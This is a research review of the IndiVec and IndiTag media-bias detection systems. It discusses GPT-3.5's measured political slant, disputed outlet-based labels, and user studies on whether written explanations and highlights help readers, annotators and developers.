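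The study can't show whether written indicators are faithful, because BERT and RoBERTa don't produce written reasons. Their attention scores come from inside the model that makes the prediction, whereas IndiVec's label comes from a separate vote. BABE covers only bias in word choice, so its marked words can't be used to test statements about missing sources or one-sided coverage. The study's warning against treating agreement with experts as evidence of faithfulness still applies to written indicators.

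BABE's marked words could still be used to test IndiVec. Researchers could blank them out, have GPT-3.5 write new descriptors, and compare the labels before and after. If the sentence about Mexican migrants lost the word "tarring" and the descriptor "Describes Donald Trump's statements negatively" stayed the same, the word could not have been the reason for it. GPT-3.5 might have relied on the rest of the sentence, or on what it had learned about how the press usually writes about Trump.

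## Slanted language models and disputed labels

Language models learn what ordinary political reporting looks like from their training texts, which may bias their output. IndiVec relies on GPT-3.5 for both its indicators and its descriptors, and on FlipBias for its labels. An indicator can therefore mislead because the model is biased or because the label is doubtful, and it is hard to tell which.

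A model can be reliable in three senses. It can give the same answer when rerun on the same text, agree with other models, or agree with people, including people of different politics. Consistency and agreement between models are weak evidence against slant. A program that calls every article "centre" is perfectly consistent and agrees perfectly with a copy of itself, but neither liberals nor conservatives would accept its answers.

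### The Bias Tendency Index

Lin, Wang and colleagues, who developed IndiVec, studied GPT-3.5's leaning in a separate paper, *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 label articles from FlipBias and ABP as left, right, centre or uncertain. They took 1,022 events from FlipBias, each with one left, one centre and one right article. GPT-3.5 called 60.5 percent of the left-labelled articles "centre". It did this less often with right-labelled articles and was better at recognising them as right.

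Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 leans left, so left-leaning coverage seems normal to it. They measure this with the first of two Bias Tendency Indexes:

BTI-1 = (left articles called centre / all left articles) − (right articles called centre / all right articles)

Suppose a topic has 40 left and 40 right articles, and the model classifies 24 of the left articles and 14 of the right ones as "centre". BTI-1 is then 24/40 − 14/40 = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. A positive value suggests a left-leaning model and a negative value a right-leaning one. For FlipBias as a whole, BTI-1 was 0.06, which implies that GPT-3.5 classified about 54 or 55 percent of the right-labelled articles as "centre". With about a thousand articles on each side, the 0.06 gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and GPT-3.5's main error was classifying both left and right articles as "centre".

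The second index covers centre articles. It subtracts the share called left from the share called right, and it was only 0.01.

BTI-1 varied much more by topic. Lin and colleagues sorted FlipBias into 152 topics by clustering indicators like IndiVec's. The table shows four of the most extreme topics. (DACA protects some immigrants who came to the United States as children from deportation.)

| Topic | BTI-1 | Articles |
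|---|---|---|
| Use of quotes and citations in journalism | 0.44 | 81 |
| Criticism of DACA and calls for stricter immigration policy | 0.29 | 89 |
| Trump administration's response to Russia sanctions | −0.27 | 71 |
| Media coverage of the Trump administration | −0.58 | 70 |

Many of these differences could be noise. If a third of a topic's articles are left and a third are right, each share is calculated from fewer than 30 articles, and BTI-1 has a standard error of about 0.14. Among 152 topics, some would reach 0.3 or more by chance. The −0.58 for coverage of the Trump administration is harder to attribute to chance. It is in the opposite direction from the overall result, so a single correction for "left-leaning" would make the results for that topic worse.

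### Attempts to remove the slant

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 labelled articles. In this table, recall is the share of left and right articles that the model classified as having a leaning.

| Version | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.394 |
| Definitions of left, right and centre | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.094 | 0.343 |
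| Nine labelled headlines | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.077 | 0.331 |
| Request for an unbiased answer | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.067 | 0.318 |
| Fine-tuned on left articles only | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Fine-tuned on equal shares of all three | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.899 | 0.517 |

Lin and colleagues call asking for an unbiased answer extremely easy yet effective, but it also cut GPT-3.5's recall by more than half, so the model missed the leaning of about 14 articles in 15. A model that labels every article "centre" has a BTI-1 of 1 − 1 = 0. The model trained only on left articles also scores zero, apparently because it labels every article "left". BTI-1 can therefore fall because a model has become less useful, so it means little without the accuracy scores.

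Equal shares of all three labels gave the best macro F1, but the share of centre articles classified as left was then 68 percentage points higher than the share classified as right. Lin and colleagues write that labelled examples in the prompt improve performance, but macro F1 fell in every version they tested on FlipBias.

### Slanted model or slanted labels

An unslanted model could produce the same BTI-1 if the labels were uneven. FlipBias articles inherit their outlet's rating, so a plain report from a left-rated newspaper counts as left. If 60 of 100 left-labelled articles and 54 of 100 right-labelled ones were plain reports, a model that correctly called every plain report "centre" would have a BTI-1 of 0.06 without leaning either way. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that they assume the human labels are unbiased.

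The news editor who checked FlipBias's headlines agreed with the ratings of left-oriented portals more consistently than with those of right-oriented portals, which is evidence against this explanation. But he was one person judging headlines from four portals.

A more recent experiment shows how much the index depends on the texts being labelled. Kennedy and colleagues had the nine models they tested on ABP write deliberately left-leaning and right-leaning summaries, which Gemini 3 Pro then labelled. It recognised 88.8 percent of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries but only 60.5 percent of its right-leaning ones. Across models, most of the mislabelled summaries were labelled "centre". If that were true of all GPT-5's mislabelled summaries, BTI-1 would be 0.112 − 0.395 = −0.28, and Gemini would seem to lean right. The same calculation for Grok 4's summaries gives only −0.12. Gemini labelled both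 sets, so the difference must come from the summaries, and GPT-5 may just have written milder right-leaning ones.

To separate the two causes, researchers need labels from people who judged the text itself, preferably people from both political sides who did not know which outlet published it.

### Newer models compared with people

Newer models can agree closely with people who judge the content directly. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of three trained research assistants. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the assistants averaged 0.87, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.88. GPT-4o also reached a macro F1 of 0.783 against human labels from an earlier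 media bias study, while the best score on ABP was 0.462. Outlet-based labels probably account for part of that gap, though the texts and models also differ. Three assistants trained for the same task may agree with one another more than members of the public would.

Results are less favourable for other tasks. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports that three models overused the neutral label when judging stances on abortion, and so underestimated the share of texts opposed to it by 24 to 40 percentage points. None of four changes to the prompt worked for all three models. If a model writing descriptors had the same tendency, it would produce too many statements such as "maintains a balanced tone", which would match neutral indicators.

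A model can also recognise slant and still prefer it. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, had seven open models write articles from Democratic and Republican perspectives and then choose between their own articles with the labels removed. All seven chose the Democratic version more often, from 52 percent of the time for Command R+ to 76 percent for Phi-4. This preference may not be purely political, since the models may have written better Democratic articles. On economic topics, the models identified the neutral article among three 68 to 85 percent of the time, and their agreement with human annotators was moderate (0.40 to 0.47, where 0 is chance).

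*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison across definitions of bias. In the study, 354 people in the United States each rated six news articles from a set of 300 for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, and four models rated all 300. Each rating used one of several definitions of that type of bias.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with each other (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82) much more than any of the models agreed with people (0.26 to 0.51). Some of this gap is noise in the human ratings, because people given the same definition also disagreed considerably (alpha 0.39). But Wessel and colleagues warn that high agreement between two models can hide a departure from human judgement that both share. The problem is more extreme in IndiVec's confidence filter, where GPT-3.5 checks its own indicators.

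Changing the definition also affected models more than people. For political bias, it moved people's average rating by at most 0.19 points on a six-point scale and GPT-4o's by 0.76. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it could not be used to detect these shifts. The guide in IndiVec's prompt serves as a definition, so a differently worded guide might produce a noticeably different database from the same articles.

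Raters' own politics had surprisingly little effect, changing ratings by less than 0.10 points after accounting for the definition. But this is an average over articles from left, centre and right outlets. If conservatives rated left-leaning articles as more biased and liberals did the same for right-leaning ones, the two effects could cancel out. To find out whose judgement the model shares, researchers would have to compare it with liberal and conservative raters separately on each kind of article.

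We know least about how much results vary between repeated runs. Wessel and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. They also ran GPT-4o at 0.7 and found that the definitions still mattered, but that doesn't show how often a given article's rating changes. For IndiVec, a rerun could produce different descriptors and therefore different votes, even with the same database. Running each article ten times and counting the changed labels would be an easy way to test this.

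### Whether the outlet's name changes the answer

Language models can often predict an outlet's bias rating from its name alone. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of outlets as left, centre or right with those from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Given only the name, Llama 3 70B matched the website's rating 87.4 percent of the time. This fell to 75.0 percent when the model was also given summaries of five articles, while GPT-3.5 improved from 63.6 to 73.0 percent.

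The two tests aren't directly comparable. The published scores imply that the test with articles used a balanced set of 100 outlets, while the test with names used a larger set in which centre outlets were more common. Llama 3 also wrote the summaries, which may have removed the loaded wording. But the result for names alone shows that a model can often give an outlet's rating without reading anything the outlet published. In a separate analysis of their best classifiers, Mujahid and colleagues found more errors for less popular outlets and those outside the United States.

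*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how outlets' names affect which articles language models choose. For each of 3,855 events on AllSides, a model chose between a left, a centre and a right article, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped between articles. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and swapping them changed the choices again. Many models, especially larger ones, preferred left and centre outlets, and would choose a right-leaning story if it carried such an outlet's name. Telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

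Khan and colleagues measured which article a model chose but did not measure which leaning it assigned. Still, a model that prefers an article because of its outlet might also describe that article as more balanced.

Telling a model who wrote a text can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge the same text differently when it is attributed to different authors. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts one of their cases, in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to 0 when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation mentioned that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cautions that such reasoning suggests possible causes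 without showing what actually produced the rating. IndiVec's short descriptors would leave even less room for such a clue. Removing outlet and author names from the text before GPT-3.5 reads it would be a simple precaution, though the model might still recognise an outlet's style.

### How a doubtful label becomes a vote

Disputed labels can enter the system. For example, BABE's annotators labelled the sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants "biased", but Lin and colleagues use it as an example of a label that may be wrong.

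In the main version of IndiVec, the sentence is only a test case. If the system calls it biased, the answer counts as correct, so a wrong label would reward a wrong prediction. But Lin and colleagues also built a version of the database from BABE. If the sentence were among those used, its label would pass through three steps:

1. The prompt would present the sentence to GPT-3.5 as biased, and GPT-3.5 might write "Frames Trump's statements as damaging to US-Mexico ties".
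2. The database would store this statement with the label "biased".
3. A later report that quotes economists on the cost of tariffs might produce a similar descriptor, and the stored statement would cast a vote for "biased".

Voting can correct random errors. Suppose a descriptor's ten nearest indicators should all have the same label, there are only two labels, and each stored label has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. The wrong label would win a majority only 0.6 percent of the time and tie another 2.6 percent of the time. Errors in FlipBias aren't independent, though, because each outlet's rating is applied to everything it publishes. If an outlet runs many agency reports about doping, the nearest indicators to a descriptor about doping may all have the same wrong label, and using ten votes is then no more reliable than using one.

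A slanted model can make this worse when indicators that conflict with the label are deleted. Take 1,000 left and 1,000 right articles, and suppose GPT-3.5 calls them "neutral" as often as it chose "centre" in the 2024 study. Deletion would remove the indicators from 605 left articles and about 545 right ones, leaving 395 and 455. The remaining indicators would then come from about 15 percent more right articles than left ones. This probably overstates the effect, since GPT-3.5 receives the label when it writes indicators and may follow it. The flipped-label test would measure how often it does.

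Lin and colleagues list wrong indicator labels among IndiVec's limitations and suggest human annotators or further training with AI feedback as remedies. AI feedback would help with random mistakes, but it could reinforce a slant that the models share.

### Exposing a bad label or defending it

Lin and colleagues argue that indicators can help people find and correct bad labels. A reviewer of the Trump sentence might accept the indicator "Describes Donald Trump's statements negatively" as true but decide that reporting an insult negatively isn't bias, and change the label. *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models* (2024) also proposes revising labels, using structured dialogues between language models. It warns that a label that agrees with biased content reinforces the bias.

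The opposing argument is that giving a reason for a doubtful label makes it look settled. People who read GPT-3's arguments that harmless tweets were hateful rated the tweets as more hateful, and an indicator could have the same effect on a reviewer. The risk is greatest when the reviewer only has to decide whether the model's answer is acceptable. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) uses this kind of validation instead of independent labelling because people rarely agree closely when they label whole articles. This is a sensible way to catch plain mistakes. But if both "neutral" and "left" are defensible for an article, a reviewer might approve whichever one the model proposed, so a high approval rate would be weak evidence that the model is unslanted.

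Indicators help a reviewer question the label of the text being classified, which the reviewer can read, but not the labels in the database, because indicators are shown without their original articles. Linking each indicator to its source article would let the reviewer check those labels too. Reviewers would also be less likely to defer to the model if they labelled the text first and then saw reasons for each possible label.

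### Training a classifier on labels from language models

Developers could avoid outlet ratings by having language models label the texts. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) tested this for lexical bias. Three small open models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B) labelled 64,712 news sentences by majority vote. The researchers kept 48,330 of these, balanced between biased and non-biased sentences within each of five political groups of outlets. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 34,000 of the sentences they kept.

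They compared it with a RoBERTa model trained on about 3,000 of BABE's human labels. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Source of training labels | Sentences | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 0.678 | 0.174 |
| Language models | 34,000 | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Language models, smaller selection | 3,000 | 0.638 | 0.201 |

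The classifier trained on model-made labels did nearly as well as the other on BABE, where the other had the advantage of training on the same dataset, and slightly better on BASIL. Both did poorly on BASIL, partly because Horych and colleagues counted its examples of informational bias as non-biased. They trained each classifier only once, so the small differences may not replicate.

The classifier trained on model-made labels also did better than the models that produced those labels. The majority vote of the three models scored 0.639 on BABE, and the best single model scored 0.614. Training on many sentences seems to have reduced the effect of some of the models' individual mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that all three make consistently.

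Horych and colleagues then tested the classifiers on altered sentences. When they added loaded words such as "shockingly" to neutral sentences, the classifier trained on model-made labels gave the expected label, "biased", 66 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the one trained on human labels. Replacing one minority group with another should not change the label, but it stayed the same only 85 percent of the time for the classifier trained on model-made labels, compared with 90 percent for the other.

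People still had a large influence on these labels. Each prompt included up to eight BABE sentences with their human labels, and GPT-4 had written an explanation for each label. Adding the explanations to eight examples raised Llama 2 13B's score from 0.517 to 0.613. Like indicators, these explanations justify labels that people had already assigned. They helped the model reproduce the annotators' judgements, presumably including the mistaken ones.

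Balancing the dataset doesn't guarantee political fairness. If the models labeled harmless conservative sentences as biased more often than harmless liberal ones, the researchers could still end up with equal numbers of biased and non-biased sentences in each group, and the wrong labels would remain in the balanced dataset.

If a language model labelled the articles for IndiVec, the labels would describe each article's text instead of its outlet. But a language model would then supply both the label and the reason for it, so deleting indicators that conflict with the label would no longer check them against anything independent. Developers would still need a few hundred articles labelled by people of different politics to detect a slant in both the labels and the indicators.

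## Whether the explanations help readers, annotators and developers

An explanation is useful if people do a task better with it than without it, and the task depends on the user. A reader wants to notice bias, including in later articles that come without an explanation. An annotator has to label a text, and an explanation helps if it brings the label closer to what careful people would choose independently. Higher agreement between annotators isn't enough to show this, because annotators who all copy the model also agree with one another. A developer needs to find out which of a classifier's labels are wrong, and why.

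The same explanation can help a reader but mislead an annotator or developer. Suppose IndiVec labels the BABE sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants as biased only because GPT-3.5 associates Trump and Mexico with biased coverage, but displays the indicator "Uses negative language to describe Donald Trump's actions and behavior". A reader may notice "tarring" and look out for similar verbs in other articles. An annotator who doubted the label may drop those doubts. A developer would investigate how the system handles negative verbs and miss the actual fault.

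### Visual cues for readers

The best evidence about readers comes from experiments with simple visual cues. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six such cues in a study of 214 people in the United States. Participants read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one kind of cue or none. They then read six statements about abortion without any cue and clicked on the words they considered biased. The study compared their clicks with the words three researchers had already marked as biased, to test whether participants had learned something they could apply to a new topic.

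| Cue | What it displayed | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | The biased words, shaded grey | 0.510 | 1.276 |
| Gauge | Share of biased words, with low, medium and high ranges | 0.526 | 1.203 |
| Trust score | Shields for low political extremeness and few biased words | 0.488 | 1.168 |
| Emotionality | Shares of positive, negative and neutral sentiment | 0.474 | 1.077 |
| Political scale | The outlet's position from left to right | 0.446 | 1.001 |
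| Bar | Share of biased words, without ranges | 0.430 | 0.941 |
| None | – | 0.427 | 0.957 |

The last column measures how well people distinguished biased words from other words, regardless of how many words they marked:

d′ = z(share of biased words marked) − z(share of other words marked)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. If a reader marks 25 percent of the biased words and 5 percent of the others, d′ is −0.67 + 1.64 = 0.97. If the reader becomes more willing to mark words and marks 38 and 10 percent, d′ is still −0.31 + 1.28 = 0.97. The reader marks more of the biased words but is no better at telling them apart from neutral ones.

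After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the highlights and the gauge each raised F1 by 0.067. People in the control group found 25 percent of the biased words, compared with 37 percent after highlights and 38 percent after the gauge. Only the highlights clearly raised d′, and Hinterreiter suggests that people learned from the gauge how much to mark rather than which words to mark. However, the two cues had similar average d′ scores, so this difference is uncertain. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, because each group had about 30 people and six cues were compared with one control group.

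The political scale had no significant effect on detection. This suggests that the leanings attached to IndiVec's indicators may not help either, since most of them also come from AllSides' ratings of outlets. People who saw the plain bar rated the statements as less biased than the control group did. A bar that is one-third full looks low, although a statement with a third of its words biased is extreme. IndiTag's bars for left, neutral and right votes also lack reference ranges.

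Agreement with a statement's politics was the strongest predictor of poorer detection. For liberals reading liberal statements, the standardised effect on F1 was −0.73, compared with +0.33 for highlights. The −0.73 is relative to moderates, who did better by 0.34 on statements that matched their own politics, so the net loss for liberals is about 0.39, roughly enough to cancel the benefit of highlights. Conservatives showed a similar pattern on d′ but no significant one on F1, and the sample contained fewer of them. Liberals also rated liberal statements as more biased overall while finding fewer of the biased words, so readers who suspect that a text is biased may still be unable to identify the words that make it so.

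### Markings that teach and markings that distract

*Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested highlights based on human labels and on a classifier's labels. In the first experiment, 470 people rated 23 sentences from BABE and then 23 more without highlights. In the first set, one group saw biased sentences highlighted according to BABE's human labels, and another saw them highlighted according to the labels of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. On the second set, people who had seen the human-label highlights detected bias better than those who had seen no highlights, by 0.25 standard deviations. The improvement from the model's highlights was 0.21 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

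The second experiment used whole articles and included 846 people in the analysis. Participants compared two articles about gun restrictions and the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, with various combinations of markings, and then looked for bias in an unmarked article about the James Webb telescope. Marking biased phrases helped most, while marking biased sentences helped only people who had not seen marked phrases.

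Some participants could also click on a biased sentence to read a neutral version of it. This was the study's closest equivalent to a written explanation, but it did no better than highlighting alone. Among participants who saw no marked phrases, the improvement was 0.47 standard deviations with the neutral version and 0.51 without it.

Marking phrases typical of the left or right slightly lowered bias detection in the telescope article. Yet the same markings had raised the share of correct choices from 63 to 71 percent when people chose the more biased of the two training articles. Readers can therefore judge a marked article better and still learn to look for the wrong thing in other articles. An indicator such as "Focuses on Republican Party divisions" could have this effect if readers learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of bias.

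Written indicators may have an advantage over highlighted words because they can describe framing. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that replacing emotive words with moderate synonyms had no detectable effect on how biased conservatives found partisan news, but changing how an article framed the issue did have an effect. If readers object mainly to framing, marking single words will miss much of what bothers them.

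The benefits of any cue may also be brief. Both experiments trained and tested people in the same session. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), which tested how well people recognised propaganda without a tool's help, concludes that one session of training is not enough.

### Written explanations for readers

None of these experiments tested written indicators like IndiVec's. Spinde and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which annotations that marked and explained biased language made readers more aware of bias. But people had made the annotations by hand, and the study measured readers' impressions rather than their ability to find bias.

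*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that underlines possible logical fallacies in news articles and uses a language model to explain them in a few sentences. Fifty people tried it on prepared examples and gave it average ratings of 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 for detecting, marking and explaining fallacies. Their ratings of the language model itself, including whether its results seemed trustworthy, averaged 3.74. The researchers didn't test whether participants could find fallacies afterwards, or whether they noticed when the model was wrong. Five experts also reviewed the tool. One, who studied Chinese propaganda, pointed out that this expertise was little help in judging claims about the Iowa caucuses or climate change, a difficulty ordinary readers would have with most subjects.

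*Media Bias Detector* displays the topics, tone and political leaning of news coverage, as labelled by language models. In its evaluation, 128 of 150 news consumers trusted the labels "mostly" or "somewhat", but brief use of the tool did not significantly change their general views of bias in the news. Telling them that AI had produced the labels did not change their average trust, while telling them that people checked samples of the labels raised it.

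Participants' answers to specific questions did change. Before using the tool, they were divided over whether the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic coverage in 2024 favoured either party. Afterwards, 101 of them called it neutral, which was the tool's label and which the evaluation counts as the correct answer. This shows that people could read the display and believed it, but they would probably have believed a wrong label just as readily.

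### Decisions with the help of concepts

Studies of concept bottleneck models provide better evidence on whether people can use an explanation to catch a classifier's mistakes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two studies with 705 participants in total. Participants decided whether emails were fraudulent in one study and which of two sparrow species a photograph showed in the other. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model had misclassified. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

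| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the label alone in either study. However, people who saw fixed concepts correctly judged 68 percent of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and each participant saw just two such emails.

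The overall scores imply that both groups were right about 87 percent of the time when the model was right. The benefit of concepts should therefore depend on how often the model is wrong. If a model were wrong on 40 percent of emails and people behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be:

- label alone: 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.74
- label and concepts: 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.79

With only the label, people would then do slightly worse than the 76 percent they reached without help. IndiVec was wrong on about 43 percent of FlipBias articles, so an explanation that helped people resist its mistakes would be valuable. People might also trust such an unreliable model less, which would change both figures.

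In the bird study, where users could easily check the concepts, participants who could change them altered 33 percent of the wrong values and only 5 percent of the correct ones. They were right on 88 percent of the photographs where they changed something, compared with 79 percent of the others. About a third of them never changed anything. Excluding these participants raised the group's accuracy to 86 percent, significantly above that of the label-only group, although those who made changes may have been more motivated to begin with.

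With emails, participants changed 22 percent of the wrong values and 9 percent of the correct ones, and these changes didn't improve their decisions. Bogani and colleagues suggest that the email concepts were harder to judge. Identifying "time pressure" or "operational tone" in an email is partly a matter of opinion, unlike seeing a striped chest in a photograph.

Emails are the closer comparison for media bias, because the items are texts, the task is familiar and the concepts are open to interpretation. Statements about one-sided coverage may be harder to judge, since readers often can't see what an article has left out. Whether an email is fraudulent also depends on a fact about the sender, and media bias research has no such fact to rely on. The email study limited the display to six concepts to keep it manageable, while IndiVec would give a reader about 40 indicators for a typical FlipBias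 article.

### Annotating articles in IndiTag

IndiTag is meant for annotators as well as readers. A user pastes in an article or uploads a file with many articles, and the system displays the matches and votes for each one, with links from the descriptors to the text. Users can also enter their own descriptors and see how they apply to the article, so they can look for a kind of bias that the language model missed.

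Annotators can label articles online, add comments and download the results. The download includes the descriptors, the matched indicators and the links to the text, so another researcher can see what information the annotator had. This record would be useful for studying how the system influences people.

Lin and colleagues call the interface intuitive and expect it to help people judge articles, but their paper reports no user study and evaluates only how well the system predicts labels. The IndiVec paper uses a few example texts to argue that the descriptors help annotators. Lin and colleagues expect the descriptors to help more with long articles, where people may not find the bias quickly, than with single sentences. That is plausible, but one-sided descriptors are also harder to notice in a long article.

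Related projects have used automatic markings to collect better annotations. Spinde and colleagues cite NewsUnfold, a news-reading application whose users gave feedback on AI-generated bias highlights. Agreement between annotators was 26 percent higher than in the original dataset. Higher agreement alone doesn't show whether the highlights drew people's attention to the same real problems or people deferred to the same suggestions.

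### Convincing explanations of doubtful labels

Wang and colleagues ran the closest available test of written explanations for political labels. They had 124 people classify news articles as left, centre or right and rate their confidence. Participants then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation and could change their answer.

Participants became more confident after seeing the model's answer, whether or not its label matched the outlet's rating. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 10 percent of answers changed after brief explanations (odds of 10 to 90), about 25 percent would change after detailed ones (odds of 30 to 90).

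A mismatch with the outlet's rating doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, so some participants may have had good reasons to switch. Their confidence rose even when the model's label was doubtful, which is worrying because an annotator's confidence would then be a poor way to decide which labels need checking. Both groups saw an explanation, so the study compared amounts of detail and can't show how people would have reacted to a label alone.

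The earlier study, in which GPT-3's arguments made people rate harmless tweets as more hateful, is clearer evidence of harm. Bogani and colleagues' email study seems to suggest the opposite, since concepts helped people reject wrong labels. The form of the explanation may account for the difference. A list of concepts shows which features the model did and did not detect, including those that count against its label, whereas GPT-3 argued for only one side.

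IndiTag's bar shows the votes against the winning label, but the descriptors GPT-3.5 wrote may all fit one answer. Researchers could measure how often the display sways annotators if IndiTag hid the votes until the annotator chose a label, then showed them and recorded any change.

### Finding a classifier's errors

Developers could collect users' corrections to find out where a classifier goes wrong. Bogani and colleagues' results suggest how noisy this information would be. Suppose that a model gets 200 out of 1,000 concept values wrong and people change values at the rates in the two studies:

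| Task | Wrong values changed | Correct values changed | Share of changes that fix an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 44 | 72 | 38% |
| Birds | 66 | 40 | 62% |

With emails, most of the reported errors would not be errors according to the dataset, though some might reveal doubtful concept labels. A developer could still use the reports to decide what to examine first, because a changed value would be wrong 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random value.

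IndiVec's explanations should help developers most with errors in the search and the vote. A developer doesn't need to know how GPT-3.5 works to see that the search was wrong to match Russia's doping ban with an indicator about an alleged robbery by athletes. Developers can also use the explanations to notice that one badly chosen indicator keeps appearing in wrong predictions. The explanations are much less helpful if the error began when GPT-3.5 chose the descriptors. Nobody has tested whether developers find more errors with IndiVec's explanations than with the labels and texts alone.

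### Training a model on rationales

Developers can also train models on explanations. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves a model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open language model, on 18 datasets, training one version to give only the answer and another to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

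Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets, and it also helped with science questions. The losses were on other kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, topic classification and recognising paraphrases. The pattern persisted with other models and stronger rationale writers.

Calibration improved more often. On 12 tasks, the model trained on rationales had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than the model trained on answers alone. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed with the most common one. The two kinds of improvement were closely related:

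improvement in calibration = 0.75 × improvement in accuracy + 0.046

If rationales lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, this formula would give 0.75 × (−0.03) + 0.046, or about 0.02, so calibration would still improve slightly. If accuracy fell by more than about 6 points, calibration would worsen too.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to task difficulty, because rationales helped most on tasks where the answer-only model did badly. Labelling a sentence as biased is probably more like judging its sentiment than solving an arithmetic problem, so training on indicators might not raise accuracy. Better calibration could still be useful, because a newsroom could send low-confidence cases to a person. But the study did not include media bias, and it used correct answers, whereas many bias labels are doubtful.

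### Whether an unfaithful explanation can be useful

The experiments with readers support the claim that an explanation can help readers learn without being faithful to the model. The highlights in Hinterreiter's study came from three researchers, not a classifier, so they could not have reflected a model's reasons. Yet they were the only cue that clearly improved both measures of detection. They worked because they marked words that trained people considered biased. A written indicator could teach in the same way if it were true of the article and described a real fault, even if it had nothing to do with the system's label.

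The claim that explanations help is weaker when people use them to decide whether to believe the label. A reader who finds the cited word "tarring" in the text may trust the system's other labels too much, even if the word did not affect this label. Annotators face the same problem, but could partly avoid it by reading the observations without a label.

An unfaithful explanation usually wastes developers' time, because they will try to fix something that didn't cause the error. It may still lead them by accident to a real problem, such as a false statement in the database.

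An experiment could separate these uses by comparing three groups of readers. One group would see IndiVec's matched indicators, another would see equally accurate statements written by someone who had not seen the system's label, and the third would see only the label. If the first two groups became equally good at finding bias in unmarked articles, faithfulness would not matter for learning. The researchers would also count how often each group accepted a wrong label.

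To test whether the explanations help developers, researchers could plant a fault, such as labelling every indicator from one right-leaning outlet's articles "left", and measure how many developers find it with and without the explanations. Both experiments would need human participants. Language models overestimated how much their own edits would help readers in *Can AI Debias the News?*, so their predictions would be a poor substitute for results from people.
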